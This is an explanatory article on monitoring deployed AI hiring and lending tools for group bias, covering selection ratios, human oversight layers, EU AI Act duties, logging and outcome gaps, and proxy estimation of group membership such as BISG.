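# Bias monitoring tools and human oversight of deployed AI systems

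## What bias monitoring is and what human oversight requires

Bias monitoring means repeatedly measuring, after launch, whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. A monitor counts the outcomes for each group from the system's decisions about real people, such as who gets an interview or a loan. It then compares the groups and reports the results to someone who can act on them. The most important comparisons involve protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that discrimination law covers.

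Observability tools and dashboards support this work. An observability tool records a running system's inputs, outputs and errors so that people can examine its behaviour. A dashboard displays monitoring results and alerts. An organisation can have both and still not monitor for bias. The observability tool may log every decision without recording which group each person belongs to, and the dashboard may show only response times and error counts.

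### A screening tool and its monthly figures

In a hypothetical example, an employer buys a screening tool from a software company. Under EU law, the software company is the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it. Each month 2,000 people apply for jobs, and the tool selects some for interview. The applicants fall into two groups, such as men and women or two ethnic groups.

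| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Selected | 480 | 96 | 576 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 24% | 28.8% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The selection ratio is group B's rate divided by the rate of group A, the reference group, which here is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. At group A's rate, 120 people from group B would have reached an interview instead of 96, a gap of 24 people a month. The window is the period or batch of cases over which a monitor computes one result, in this case a month.

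A dashboard that displayed only the right-hand column would show none of this. The total would still be 576 if the tool had selected 461 people from group A and 115 from group B, which would make the two groups' selection rates as close to equal as possible.

The ratio of 0.80 is a disparity, a measured difference between groups whatever its cause. A disparity may be evidence of discrimination, which is treatment or effect that the law forbids, but the two are not the same. The difference could arise because fewer applicants in group B hold a licence that the job requires, or because the tool marks people down for career breaks that have no bearing on the work, and the table does not show which.

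### Monitoring compared with an audit before launch

An audit before launch examines a tool once, usually on test cases or past records. The employer could have run the tool on last year's applications, found nearly equal selection rates and started using it in good faith. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such tests fall short because testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use, and because AI systems often produce different outputs from the same input.

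The second reason applies mainly to generative systems such as chatbots, because a conventional scoring model gives the same application the same score every time. The first reason matters more for the screening tool. If the employer advertises somewhere new and attracts a different mix of applicants, the provider ships an update, or a manager raises the pass mark, last year's result no longer describes the tool in use.

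Audits remain useful alongside monitoring because an auditor can test the tool on pairs of applications that differ in a single detail, which live applicants almost never supply. Practitioners have not agreed on where monitoring ends and auditing begins. Rao and colleagues include "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" in their collection of open questions.

### What a reviewer of single cases cannot see

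Suppose the employer doesn't use group figures and relies on a recruiter who reads the tool's decisions one at a time and can overturn any of them. Group B receives 304 rejections a month. At group A's selection rate, about 24 of those applicants would have been selected, but nothing identifies which 24. Each rejection has a plausible reason, such as a missing certificate or a short work history, and the 1,120 rejections in group A have similar reasons.

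Spot checks do not help much. If the recruiter reads 50 applications at random, about 10 will come from group B. The recruiter should expect 2.4 selections among them at a selection rate of 24% and 3 at a rate of 30%, and would have to notice a difference of 0.6 selections. Reading more applications helps only if the recruiter keeps a tally by group, which is a manual form of bias monitoring.

Reviewing individual cases is still useful. A recruiter can catch an application that the tool has misread, which selection rates would not reveal.

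People can miss a pattern even when they have all the figures, if the figures are poorly arranged. In a 1994 experiment, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, subjects saw the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of a hypothetical company, where one sex earned less than its qualifications warranted. They easily detected the discrimination when the better-qualified sex had the lower salary within a department, but found it harder to detect when no department showed such a reversal. The subjects were judging salaries rather than software, so the result applies to dashboards only by analogy, but it suggests that detecting bias depends partly on which numbers are shown side by side.

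### Human oversight and its layers

Someone has to review the group figures and have the power to act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar that drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

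Oversight must be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as an overseer. An organisation has to name its overseers and train them. They must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. To intervene, they need to understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to change the outcome. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough to show that it works. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

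They divide human oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person watches single outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. "Case-level oversight" is a plainer name for this, since a recruiter reviewing applications need not work quickly. In systemic oversight, people review results aggregated over many cases, often over days or weeks, and can retrain the system, redesign it or change how it is used. Monitoring group fairness is one of their examples of this layer. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

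Their hiring example puts a person in each layer. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One software module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The known weakness is transcription, which is less accurate when the audio is poor and even less accurate when the applicant's first language is also not English. These errors can lower the applicant's score.

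The hiring manager oversees individual cases. A tool warns the manager about audio quality problems and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. In the systemic layer, a technician uses a dashboard that displays fairness metrics and highlights benchmarks that are out of bounds. The technician watches for shifts in the ratings of different subgroups and can stop the scoring module. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness problem and can also stop the module.

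In Gaube and colleagues' example, the person who reads the dashboard is trained in technical benchmarks, the person trained in fairness depends on reports from others, and the person who deals with applicants sees no group figures. Someone therefore has to report a disparity before anyone qualified to interpret it sees it. The example sets no figure at which the technician must speak up, and leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training, duties and discretion. Gaube and colleagues also noticed that two formally designated overseers might each leave the matter to the other. They invented the example rather than observing a real employer, so it illustrates how the roles fit together but offers no evidence that the arrangement catches discrimination.

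### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this arrangement into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseers need to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. They must also be able to override an output and to stop the system.

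Much of that list describes work on individual cases. The duty to enable monitoring can be read more broadly, and *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the Act, gives dashboard warnings as an example of how to meet it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that oversight under Article 14 clearly extends beyond accuracy errors to the protection of fundamental rights. Using hiring as an example, they ask whether the deployer's overseer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness.

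*Article 26* of the Act sets out the employer's duties as deployer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and retain the automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

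After the sale, the software company, as provider, must still monitor the AI system. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's text, requires a documented post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

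None of the three articles mentions selection rates or any other comparison between groups, or gives a figure at which a disparity becomes a risk. They support group-level monitoring only by inference, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right, overseers must be in a position to reduce risks to such rights, and reviewing single cases cannot detect this risk. That seems the better reading, but a deployer who monitored only error rates could reply that the wording does not require anything more specific. Amendments in July 2026 widened the permission to process sensitive personal data for detecting bias but, as the law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), did not make bias detection mandatory.

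The same amendments postponed the main duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the screening tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 72 is outside the postponed sections, but it has little practical effect before those dates because it requires providers to check compliance with rules that will not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the rules for high-risk systems under these two dates.

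These rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before its start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that bought the screening tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without having any of these duties if its design did not change significantly, though discrimination law would still apply to the results.

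### The lack of agreed methods

To find out what practitioners lack for monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants. These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues also give a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team classified excerpts from 87 papers in the same way.

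The first gap they list is a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and others wanted to know what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly. Some blamed the variety of uses, saying that a shared monitoring platform is hard to build when every application computes its metrics differently.

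The report divides monitoring into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts, with no separate category for bias. Under large-scale impacts, it includes a participant's question about how to see whether certain groups suffer adverse events disproportionately, and a concern from the research literature about harms that may be "unobservable at the individual level".

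This testimony comes from notes, much of it is about generative AI, and NIST tested no tools. Selection rates are simple to calculate for a system that returns a yes or a no, but the employer in the example would lack guidance on how often to calculate them, for which groups, and what result should make someone act.

### From a logged decision to a correction

For the ratio of 0.80 to do group B any good, several things have to happen in order:

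1. The tool, or software attached to it, records each application and each decision.
2. The employer finds out or estimates which applicants belong to which group, within the limits that the law sets on sensitive data.
3. The monitor turns those records into a measure of disparity, such as the selection ratio.
4. A rule separates a gap that deserves an alert from one that chance could produce in a single month.
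5. Someone with legal knowledge judges whether the disparity points to discrimination.
6. An overseer reads the alert, takes it seriously and decides to act, which people can fail to do with the evidence in front of them.
7. Someone with the authority to do so changes or stops the tool, and the next windows reveal whether the correction worked.

Language models make this sequence difficult from the first step, because a monitor cannot count paragraphs of advice the way it counts yes-or-no decisions.

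## The records a monitor works from, and what they leave out

Calculating the selection ratio of 0.80 in the screening example requires only each applicant's group and whether the tool selected that person. With only those two facts, an employer can see a gap but cannot tell whether the tool or the recruiter produced it, whether it began with a software update, or whether the tool is rejecting people who would have done the job well. Answering those questions requires a fuller log, with one entry for each applicant.

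### What a usable log holds

Each entry needs a date, a case number and the applicant's group, though employers often have to obtain the group separately. Any other item missing from the entry rules out a particular comparison.

| Item in the log | What the employer cannot compare without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs the tool received | Applicants from the two groups with similar qualifications |
| Score | How close each group's rejected applicants came to the pass mark |
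| Threshold (the pass mark in force) | The effect of a new pass mark and the effect of new scores |
| Model version | Selection rates before and after an update |
| The tool's recommendation | The tool's own selection rates for the two groups |
| The person's final decision | The selection rates that applicants actually experienced |
| Any override, with reviewer, time and reason | How often, and why, reviewers overturn the tool for each group |
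| Later outcome | How often the tool is right about each group |

Ordinary logging tends to cover the software's side of this list and little of the human side. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, describes current logs as records of system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that these are not enough for high-risk work, where many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes logging the points at which a person should check the system and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this proposal with an invented hiring process and one public case, but it does not measure how much better overseers do with such logs.

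### The tool's recommendation and the recruiter's decision

Suppose the tool recommends 96 of the 400 applicants in group B, and the recruiter then adds 24 of those it rejected. The final selection rate for group B is 30%, the same as group A's. A log that kept only final decisions would show equal selection rates, and the employer would not learn about the tool's disparity until the recruiter stopped correcting it, for example while on holiday.

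The reverse can happen too. If the tool recommends 120 people from group B and the recruiter turns down 24 of them, 96 remain and the ratio is 0.80. An employer that saw only this result might ask the software company to retrain a tool whose recommendations were already equal.

Monthly totals of recommended and accepted applicants can hide how often a recruiter overturns the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends 96 applicants from group B. If the recruiter rejects 20 of them and accepts 20 others from the same group, both totals are 96, even though the recruiter overturned 40 recommendations. To detect this, the employer has to compare the recommendation and the decision for each applicant. Even when the two agree, the recruiter may have read the application and agreed with the tool, or may have clicked "accept" without opening it. A record of when the recruiter opened the application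 helps to distinguish these cases.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Selection rates are available at the end of each month, but the employer has to wait to find out whether the tool chose well. Someone who applies in January might start work in March and have a first annual review the following March. By then the tool will have screened about 28,000 more people, and the software company may have replaced the version that made the January decisions.

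Rao and colleagues quote a source that describes true outcomes after launch as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants in their workshops added that some measurements need long-term tracking, which means keeping records that the employer can still match to a person a year or more later.

Early results can also mislead, because failures tend to show up before successes. A borrower can default in the third month of a five-year loan but will rarely finish repaying it that soon. A monitor that counts outcomes as they come in will therefore overstate the failure rate, especially for the group that joined most recently.

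### Estimating performance in the meantime

Some tools estimate performance before the outcomes arrive. They start from a reference set, such as last year's applicants, for whom the employer has results. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several methods, including reweighting. Suppose that last year 90% of selected applicants without career breaks did well at interview, against 70% of those with breaks. A tenth of the people selected had breaks, so the overall success rate was 88%. If three-tenths of this month's selected applicants have breaks, reweighting last year's results to match the new mix gives an estimate of 84%.

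Other methods use the model's own confidence. If the tool gives 100 people an 80% chance of doing well, and similar forecasts were accurate last year, these methods estimate that about 80 will do well.

These methods commonly assume that the link between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, even if the mix of applicants has changed. Hiring gives many reasons to doubt this. For example, once applicants can use software to write their covering letters, a polished letter no longer predicts what it used to. The assumption can also fail for just one group. If the tool underrates people in group B, its confidence in them is too low, and an estimate based on that confidence will make their lower selection rate look justified.

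Any formula that estimates success rates before the outcomes are known needs an assumption about how scores relate to success. Two versions of next month could have identical applications and identical scores, yet people in group B who score 70 might succeed 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Until the outcomes arrive, the employer's records are the same in both versions, so any calculation from them must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

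Impossibility theorems limit how well performance and fairness can be estimated without labels (recorded outcomes). An overview by Alvarez and colleagues from NoBIAS, a research project on bias in AI, calls such estimation "a very challenging task" and cites three papers for the theorems. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), reprints this earlier overview.

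Even when the assumptions hold, estimates get worse with time. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proves that its estimate stays close to the truth if the population changes gradually. In that proof, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so it is about twelve times as large after twelve months as after one.

Published tests can be less demanding than real use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) simulated a gradual change in data with known outcomes, and assumed that the link between inputs and outcomes had not shifted near the training data. Success under those conditions is little evidence that the method would work for an employer whose job requirements have just changed. An estimate can justify reviewing the tool sooner, but it is weak evidence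 that the tool is treating group B well.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Most applicants will never have an outcome to record. The employer learns how 576 people perform at interview, but it never meets the other 1,424. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) uses the standard name for this, the selective labels problem, in which labels exist only for people who received a particular decision, usually the favourable one.

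Suppose that 360 of the 480 people selected from group A do well at interview, and 72 of the 96 selected from group B. The success rate is 75% in both groups, so the tool looks even-handed. Its mistakes among the rejected could still be very unequal:

| | Group A | Group B, if few rejected applicants were capable | Group B, if many were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and did well | 360 | 72 | 72 |
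| Rejected but would have done well | 112 | 30 | 76 |
| Share of capable applicants the tool found | 76% | 71% | 49% |

The employer's log is the same whichever of the last two columns is true, so a monitor cannot use it to calculate measures that depend on outcomes for everyone, however carefully the employer keeps its records.

A partial remedy is to let selected applicants stand in for similar people the tool rejected. Statisticians divide each known result by the person's chance of selection, so someone with a one-in-four chance counts as four people. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that this correction becomes erratic when the chance is small. At one in a hundred, a single good interview counts as a hundred. If the tool uses a fixed pass mark, the method fails completely for people below it. They had no chance of selection, so nobody in the data can stand in for them.

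The employer could estimate how many capable people the tool misses by inviting 25 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group to interview every month. After a year it would have 300 results from each group, enough for a rough estimate. Cases where the recruiter overrides a rejection are a poor substitute because the recruiter picks the applicants who look strongest.

Many employers can manage fifty extra interviews a month. In other fields, Alvarez and colleagues point out, collecting the missing outcomes can be unethical because it might mean releasing people who may commit crimes or leaving sick patients untreated. Lenders often use "reject inference" instead, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid and so again requires assumptions.

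Missing outcomes and a changing population can also distort the figures at the same time. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a correction for both problems and tested it on intensive-care records. In that test, the correction estimated a model's true error more accurately than methods that handled only one of the problems. It is designed for evaluation before launch, and it requires that past decisions depended only on information in the records. A recruiter who chose people based on an unrecorded phone call would break that condition.

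### Outcomes that carry their own bias

An employer that somehow obtained an outcome for every applicant could still miss bias if the outcome were a manager's rating. If managers rate people in group B lower for the same work, a tool trained to predict ratings will learn to do the same. A monitor that compares the tool's predictions with later ratings will find the predictions accurate for both groups.

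The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health system treated high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. But Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to treatment. They therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

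The software's cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both races, so a monitor that compared predicted with actual spending would not have detected a problem. The researchers found the disparity because they also had diagnoses and test results, and could measure illness directly. They calculated that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

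Criminal justice has a similar difficulty. As Alvarez and colleagues explain, analysts of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had to measure reoffending by rearrest within two years. The police do not detect every crime, so the two differ, and a group that the police watch more closely will have more rearrests for the same behaviour.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observed that many fairness measures take the recorded label as true, and that papers often mention possible label bias but rarely quantify it. The paper adapted signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separately measures how well a judge distinguishes good cases from bad ones and how lenient the judge is overall. The method needs an independent source of truth. An employer could compare managers' ratings of sales staff with actual sales, but many jobs offer no such check.

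### People who never enter the log

The screening tool's log begins when someone submits an application, so it omits people who never saw the advert or who saw it and decided not to apply. If an online platform showed the advert mostly to people in group A, the employer could have a selection ratio of 1.00 and still interview hardly anyone from group B. The log also contains nothing about the advert itself, which courts may treat as a discrimination matter.

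Software can also remove people after they start to apply but before the screening tool starts recording. For example, 1,700 people from group A and 600 from group B might begin a form in which an automatic question about shift work turns away 100 from group A and 200 from group B. The tool would still receive 1,600 and 400 applications and select 480 and 96. Measured from the start of the form, the selection rates would be 28% and 16%, and their ratio would be 0.57 instead of the 0.80 calculated from the tool's records.

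The employer can fix that problem by starting the log earlier. People who never open the form are harder to count. The employer can ask the advertising platform who saw the advert, or compare its applicants with the local workforce in the same occupation, but neither method shows who would have wanted the job. A low selection rate may also discourage later applicants from group B, leaving the monitor with less and less data on the people it is most important to count.

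### Logs split between provider and deployer

Two organisations usually hold the records in the table. The software company has the scores, thresholds and model versions, while the employer has the recruiter's decisions, the interview results and any data on group membership. Unless both use the same case number, neither can work out how often the recruiter overrides the tool for each group.

The gaps in the records grow when more suppliers are involved. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that privacy commitments to business customers may prevent them from sharing logs. Workshop participants also said that logging is difficult across distributed infrastructure, where separate components keep separate records. Much of this evidence concerns generative AI, but information is split among companies in the same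 way when an employer buys a screening tool as an online service.

The EU's AI Act requires logs but does not require anyone to link them together. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and these include the identity of the people who verify a match. The Act has no such list for hiring tools, so an employer cannot cite a provision requiring the software company to record the recruiter's decision or an applicant's later performance.

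Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's text of Article 26 words the employer's duty in the same way. An employer that deleted its logs after six months would have none left to match with outcomes at a first annual review, although a regulator could reasonably say that "appropriate" means longer for a hiring tool. Data protection law may also limit how long employers can keep the logs.

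Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, Articles 12 and 19 start to apply on the same dates as Article 26.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists "events for deployer monitoring" among the topics of the draft European standard EN 18229-1. That standard and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, were unfinished in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

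A company may also keep logs that it cannot use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The article gives no survey figures, but the employer can easily test its own records by asking for last March's rejections, with scores and model versions, and timing how long they take to arrive.

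Sensitive data makes the two sets of records harder to combine. The Act allows the use of such data for detecting bias only under strict conditions, one of which forbids passing the data to other parties. An employer relying on that permission would have to bring the software company's scores into its own records and make the comparison there.

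## How a monitor learns who belongs to which group

To calculate the selection ratio of 0.80, the employer has to know which 400 of its 2,000 applicants belong to group B. The application form may already record whether each applicant is a man or a woman, but it usually has no questions about ethnicity, religion or disability, and nothing in the tool's log can replace that missing information.

### Why the data are missing

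The law sometimes restricts asking people which group they belong to. American lenders must not discriminate by race, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that they may not ask credit card or car loan applicants their race, except through a voluntary question used only to check compliance. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect this information. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), American health plans and care providers lack race data on most of their patients because collecting it is expensive and because people fear discrimination if they answer.

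In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies. Disability data usually counts as health data. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so an employer can monitor for bias by sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

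An employer without the data has four ways to get it:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A voluntary question | The applicant's own description | People who decline, or whom no category fits |
| Estimating from proxies | Surname, address and census tables | A probability for each group | People whose name or address points to another group |
| Judging by appearance | First name and photograph | An observer's impression | People whose characteristic does not show |
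| Computing on split or encrypted data | Applicants' answers, in a form no single party can read | Group totals | Everyone whom the original question missed |

### Asking applicants

Self-reported data are the usual standard for judging the other methods. The employer can keep the answers from influencing decisions by asking about group membership on a separate form that neither the tool nor the recruiter has access to.

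Refusals can still distort the result. Suppose that everyone in group A answers, but 100 of the 400 people in group B leave the question blank. They might be recent immigrants who distrust the form and whose foreign qualifications the tool marks down. If the tool selects 12 of them and 84 of the other 300 people in group B, the measured selection rate for group B is 28% and the measured ratio is 0.93. The employer could treat the blanks as a separate group and see their 12% selection rate, but in practice some people in group A would leave blanks too, and the employer could not tell them apart.

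Demographic categories also change meaning with time and place. *Risks to Communities*, from the responsible AI non-profit Partnership on AI, warns against treating them as natural and fixed. A form with five boxes produces tidy data even if some of the people filling it in would have described themselves differently.

### Estimating group membership from names and addresses

The best-known proxy method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). American health researchers developed it, and US regulators later used it to look for discrimination in car lending. It combines two kinds of census data: how people with a given surname divide among racial and ethnic groups, and where the members of each group live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

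P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum on the right adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities total 1.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% belong to group B. The applicant's area is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of group A and 4 in every 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for group A and 0.4 × 0.0004 = 0.00016 for group B. Dividing 0.00016 by the total of 0.00022 gives a 73% probability that the applicant belongs to group B, although group A was more likely based on the surname alone.

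A monitor can use this result to label the applicant as B, the likelier group, or to count 0.73 of a person in group B and 0.27 in group A.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same group. This assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. Rare surnames are also a problem because, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains, standard BISG uses a generic estimate for any surname missing from the census list, and that estimate carries no information about the name. The paper replaces it with a prediction learned from the names on the list. A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names to the formula.

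BISG also needs census data on ethnicity. France's census does not ask about ethnicity, so an employer there could not build the same estimate. And a surname and an address reveal almost nothing about disability.

### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually test these methods on voter records from southern US states, where people state their race when they register. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters. An overall rate mostly reflects the largest group, and accuracy can be much lower for the smaller groups that a monitor is meant to protect.

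Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. Of the people it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black and 21.6% were white. Of those it labelled white, 10.7% were Black. By their counts, it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

The errors also differ by sex. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested BIFSG on voter files from six states and found that it correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women. The figures were 85.8% for Hispanic men and 79.0% for Hispanic women.

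Marriage explains much of this gap, because when a woman takes the surname of a husband from another group, predictions based on her surname shift toward his group. In North Carolina, Dasanaike could look up the earlier surnames of women who had changed theirs. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, predictions were correct for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one. Among Asian women in the same position, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. When Dasanaike excluded all women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the accuracy gap between Asian men and women fell from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

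Dasanaike shows that when these women are lost from the count, the distortion in a group's average depends on the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the chance of a correct label, and how far the women's outcomes differ from those of other women in their group. If the screening tool selected them at the same rate as other Asian women, the last quantity would be zero and the average would not be distorted. Among voters, these women differed politically from others of their race, so the last quantity was not zero. Even BIRDiE, a method designed to correct for errors in BISG, nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters.

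### How wrong labels change the selection ratio

Suppose that the employer uses a proxy, and that 20% of the applicants labelled B really belong to group A, while 5% of those labelled A really belong to group B. With 400 labels of B and 1,600 of A, that means 80 people on the wrong side in each direction. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the mislabelled people keep the selection rates of their true groups:

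- labelled B: 0.80 × 24% + 0.20 × 30% = 25.2%
- labelled A: 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 24% = 29.7%

A true ratio of 0.80 now shows as 0.85. Xin and colleagues prove that when errors move as many people from one group to another as they move back, they can only pull the groups' averages closer together. The employer could undo the effect if it knew the error rates. Dividing the measured gap of 4.5 percentage points by 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true gap of 6 points.

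That calculation depends entirely on the errors being unrelated to the decisions, and with addresses there is good reason to doubt it. Imagine that the tool favours applicants with short commutes from prosperous districts. The 80 people from group A who live in mostly group B districts get the label B, and the tool selects only 8 of them. The 80 people from group B who live in prosperous, mostly group A districts get the label A, and the tool selects 32 of them. The true selection rates are still 30% and 24%, but the monitor reports something quite different:

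| | True groups | Errors unrelated to decisions | Errors linked to district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A | 30% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Selection rate, B | 24% | 25.2% | 18% |
| Selection ratio | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with an extreme case. A lender approves all 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood, where 70 belong to the advantaged group, and rejects all 100 from a poor one, where 30 do. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the other group, a gap of 40 points. Labelling everyone by the majority group of their neighbourhood produces estimated rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

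Counting fractions of people would give the right answer here, because neighbours all receive the same decision. Real lenders don't always give neighbours the same decision. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using location as the only proxy. Labels overstated the racial gap in approvals, and fractions understated it. Fractions understate the gap when white applicants are approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, because the method divides each approval among groups according to the neighbourhood's make-up. Some of the white applicants' extra approvals are therefore counted towards the other groups.

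Requiring more certainty before assigning a label tended to increase the overstatement. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants who still received a label lived in the most segregated areas, where race and income are most closely linked.

The same proxy can overstate the difference for one group and understate it for another. Xin and colleagues assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for that person's postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' using self-reported race, but $3.42 higher using the proxy. For Asian voters, the difference was $2.04 using self-reported race and $1.77 using the proxy. Random labelling errors would have reduced the Black–white difference to $1.71, but the proxy's errors were linked to postcodes,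 which pushed the estimate above the self-reported figure.

### What a proxy can establish

An employer that has only proxy labels cannot tell which of the table's two right-hand columns describes its own figures. As Kallus and colleagues explain, this is because no record links a person's group to the decision about that person. The decision log contains names and addresses but not groups, and the census tables that contain groups don't include decisions.

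Suppose 100 applicants come from one area, 80 in group A and 20 in group B, and the tool selects 30 of them. Those 30 might include all 20 people from group B, or none of them. Group B's selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and group A's from 12.5% to 37.5%. Kallus and colleagues developed methods to calculate the full range of disparities that fits the data, and they recommend reporting this range instead of a single number.

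The range can be too wide to help. With county and income as proxies for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, every range contained the true disparity, but every range also included zero. BISG would probably have narrowed the ranges, but it needs surnames, which the public data lacked. Better proxies give firmer answers. In a test on patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, genetic data were enough to show that a dosing algorithm missed the need for a high dose more often in Asian patients than in others.

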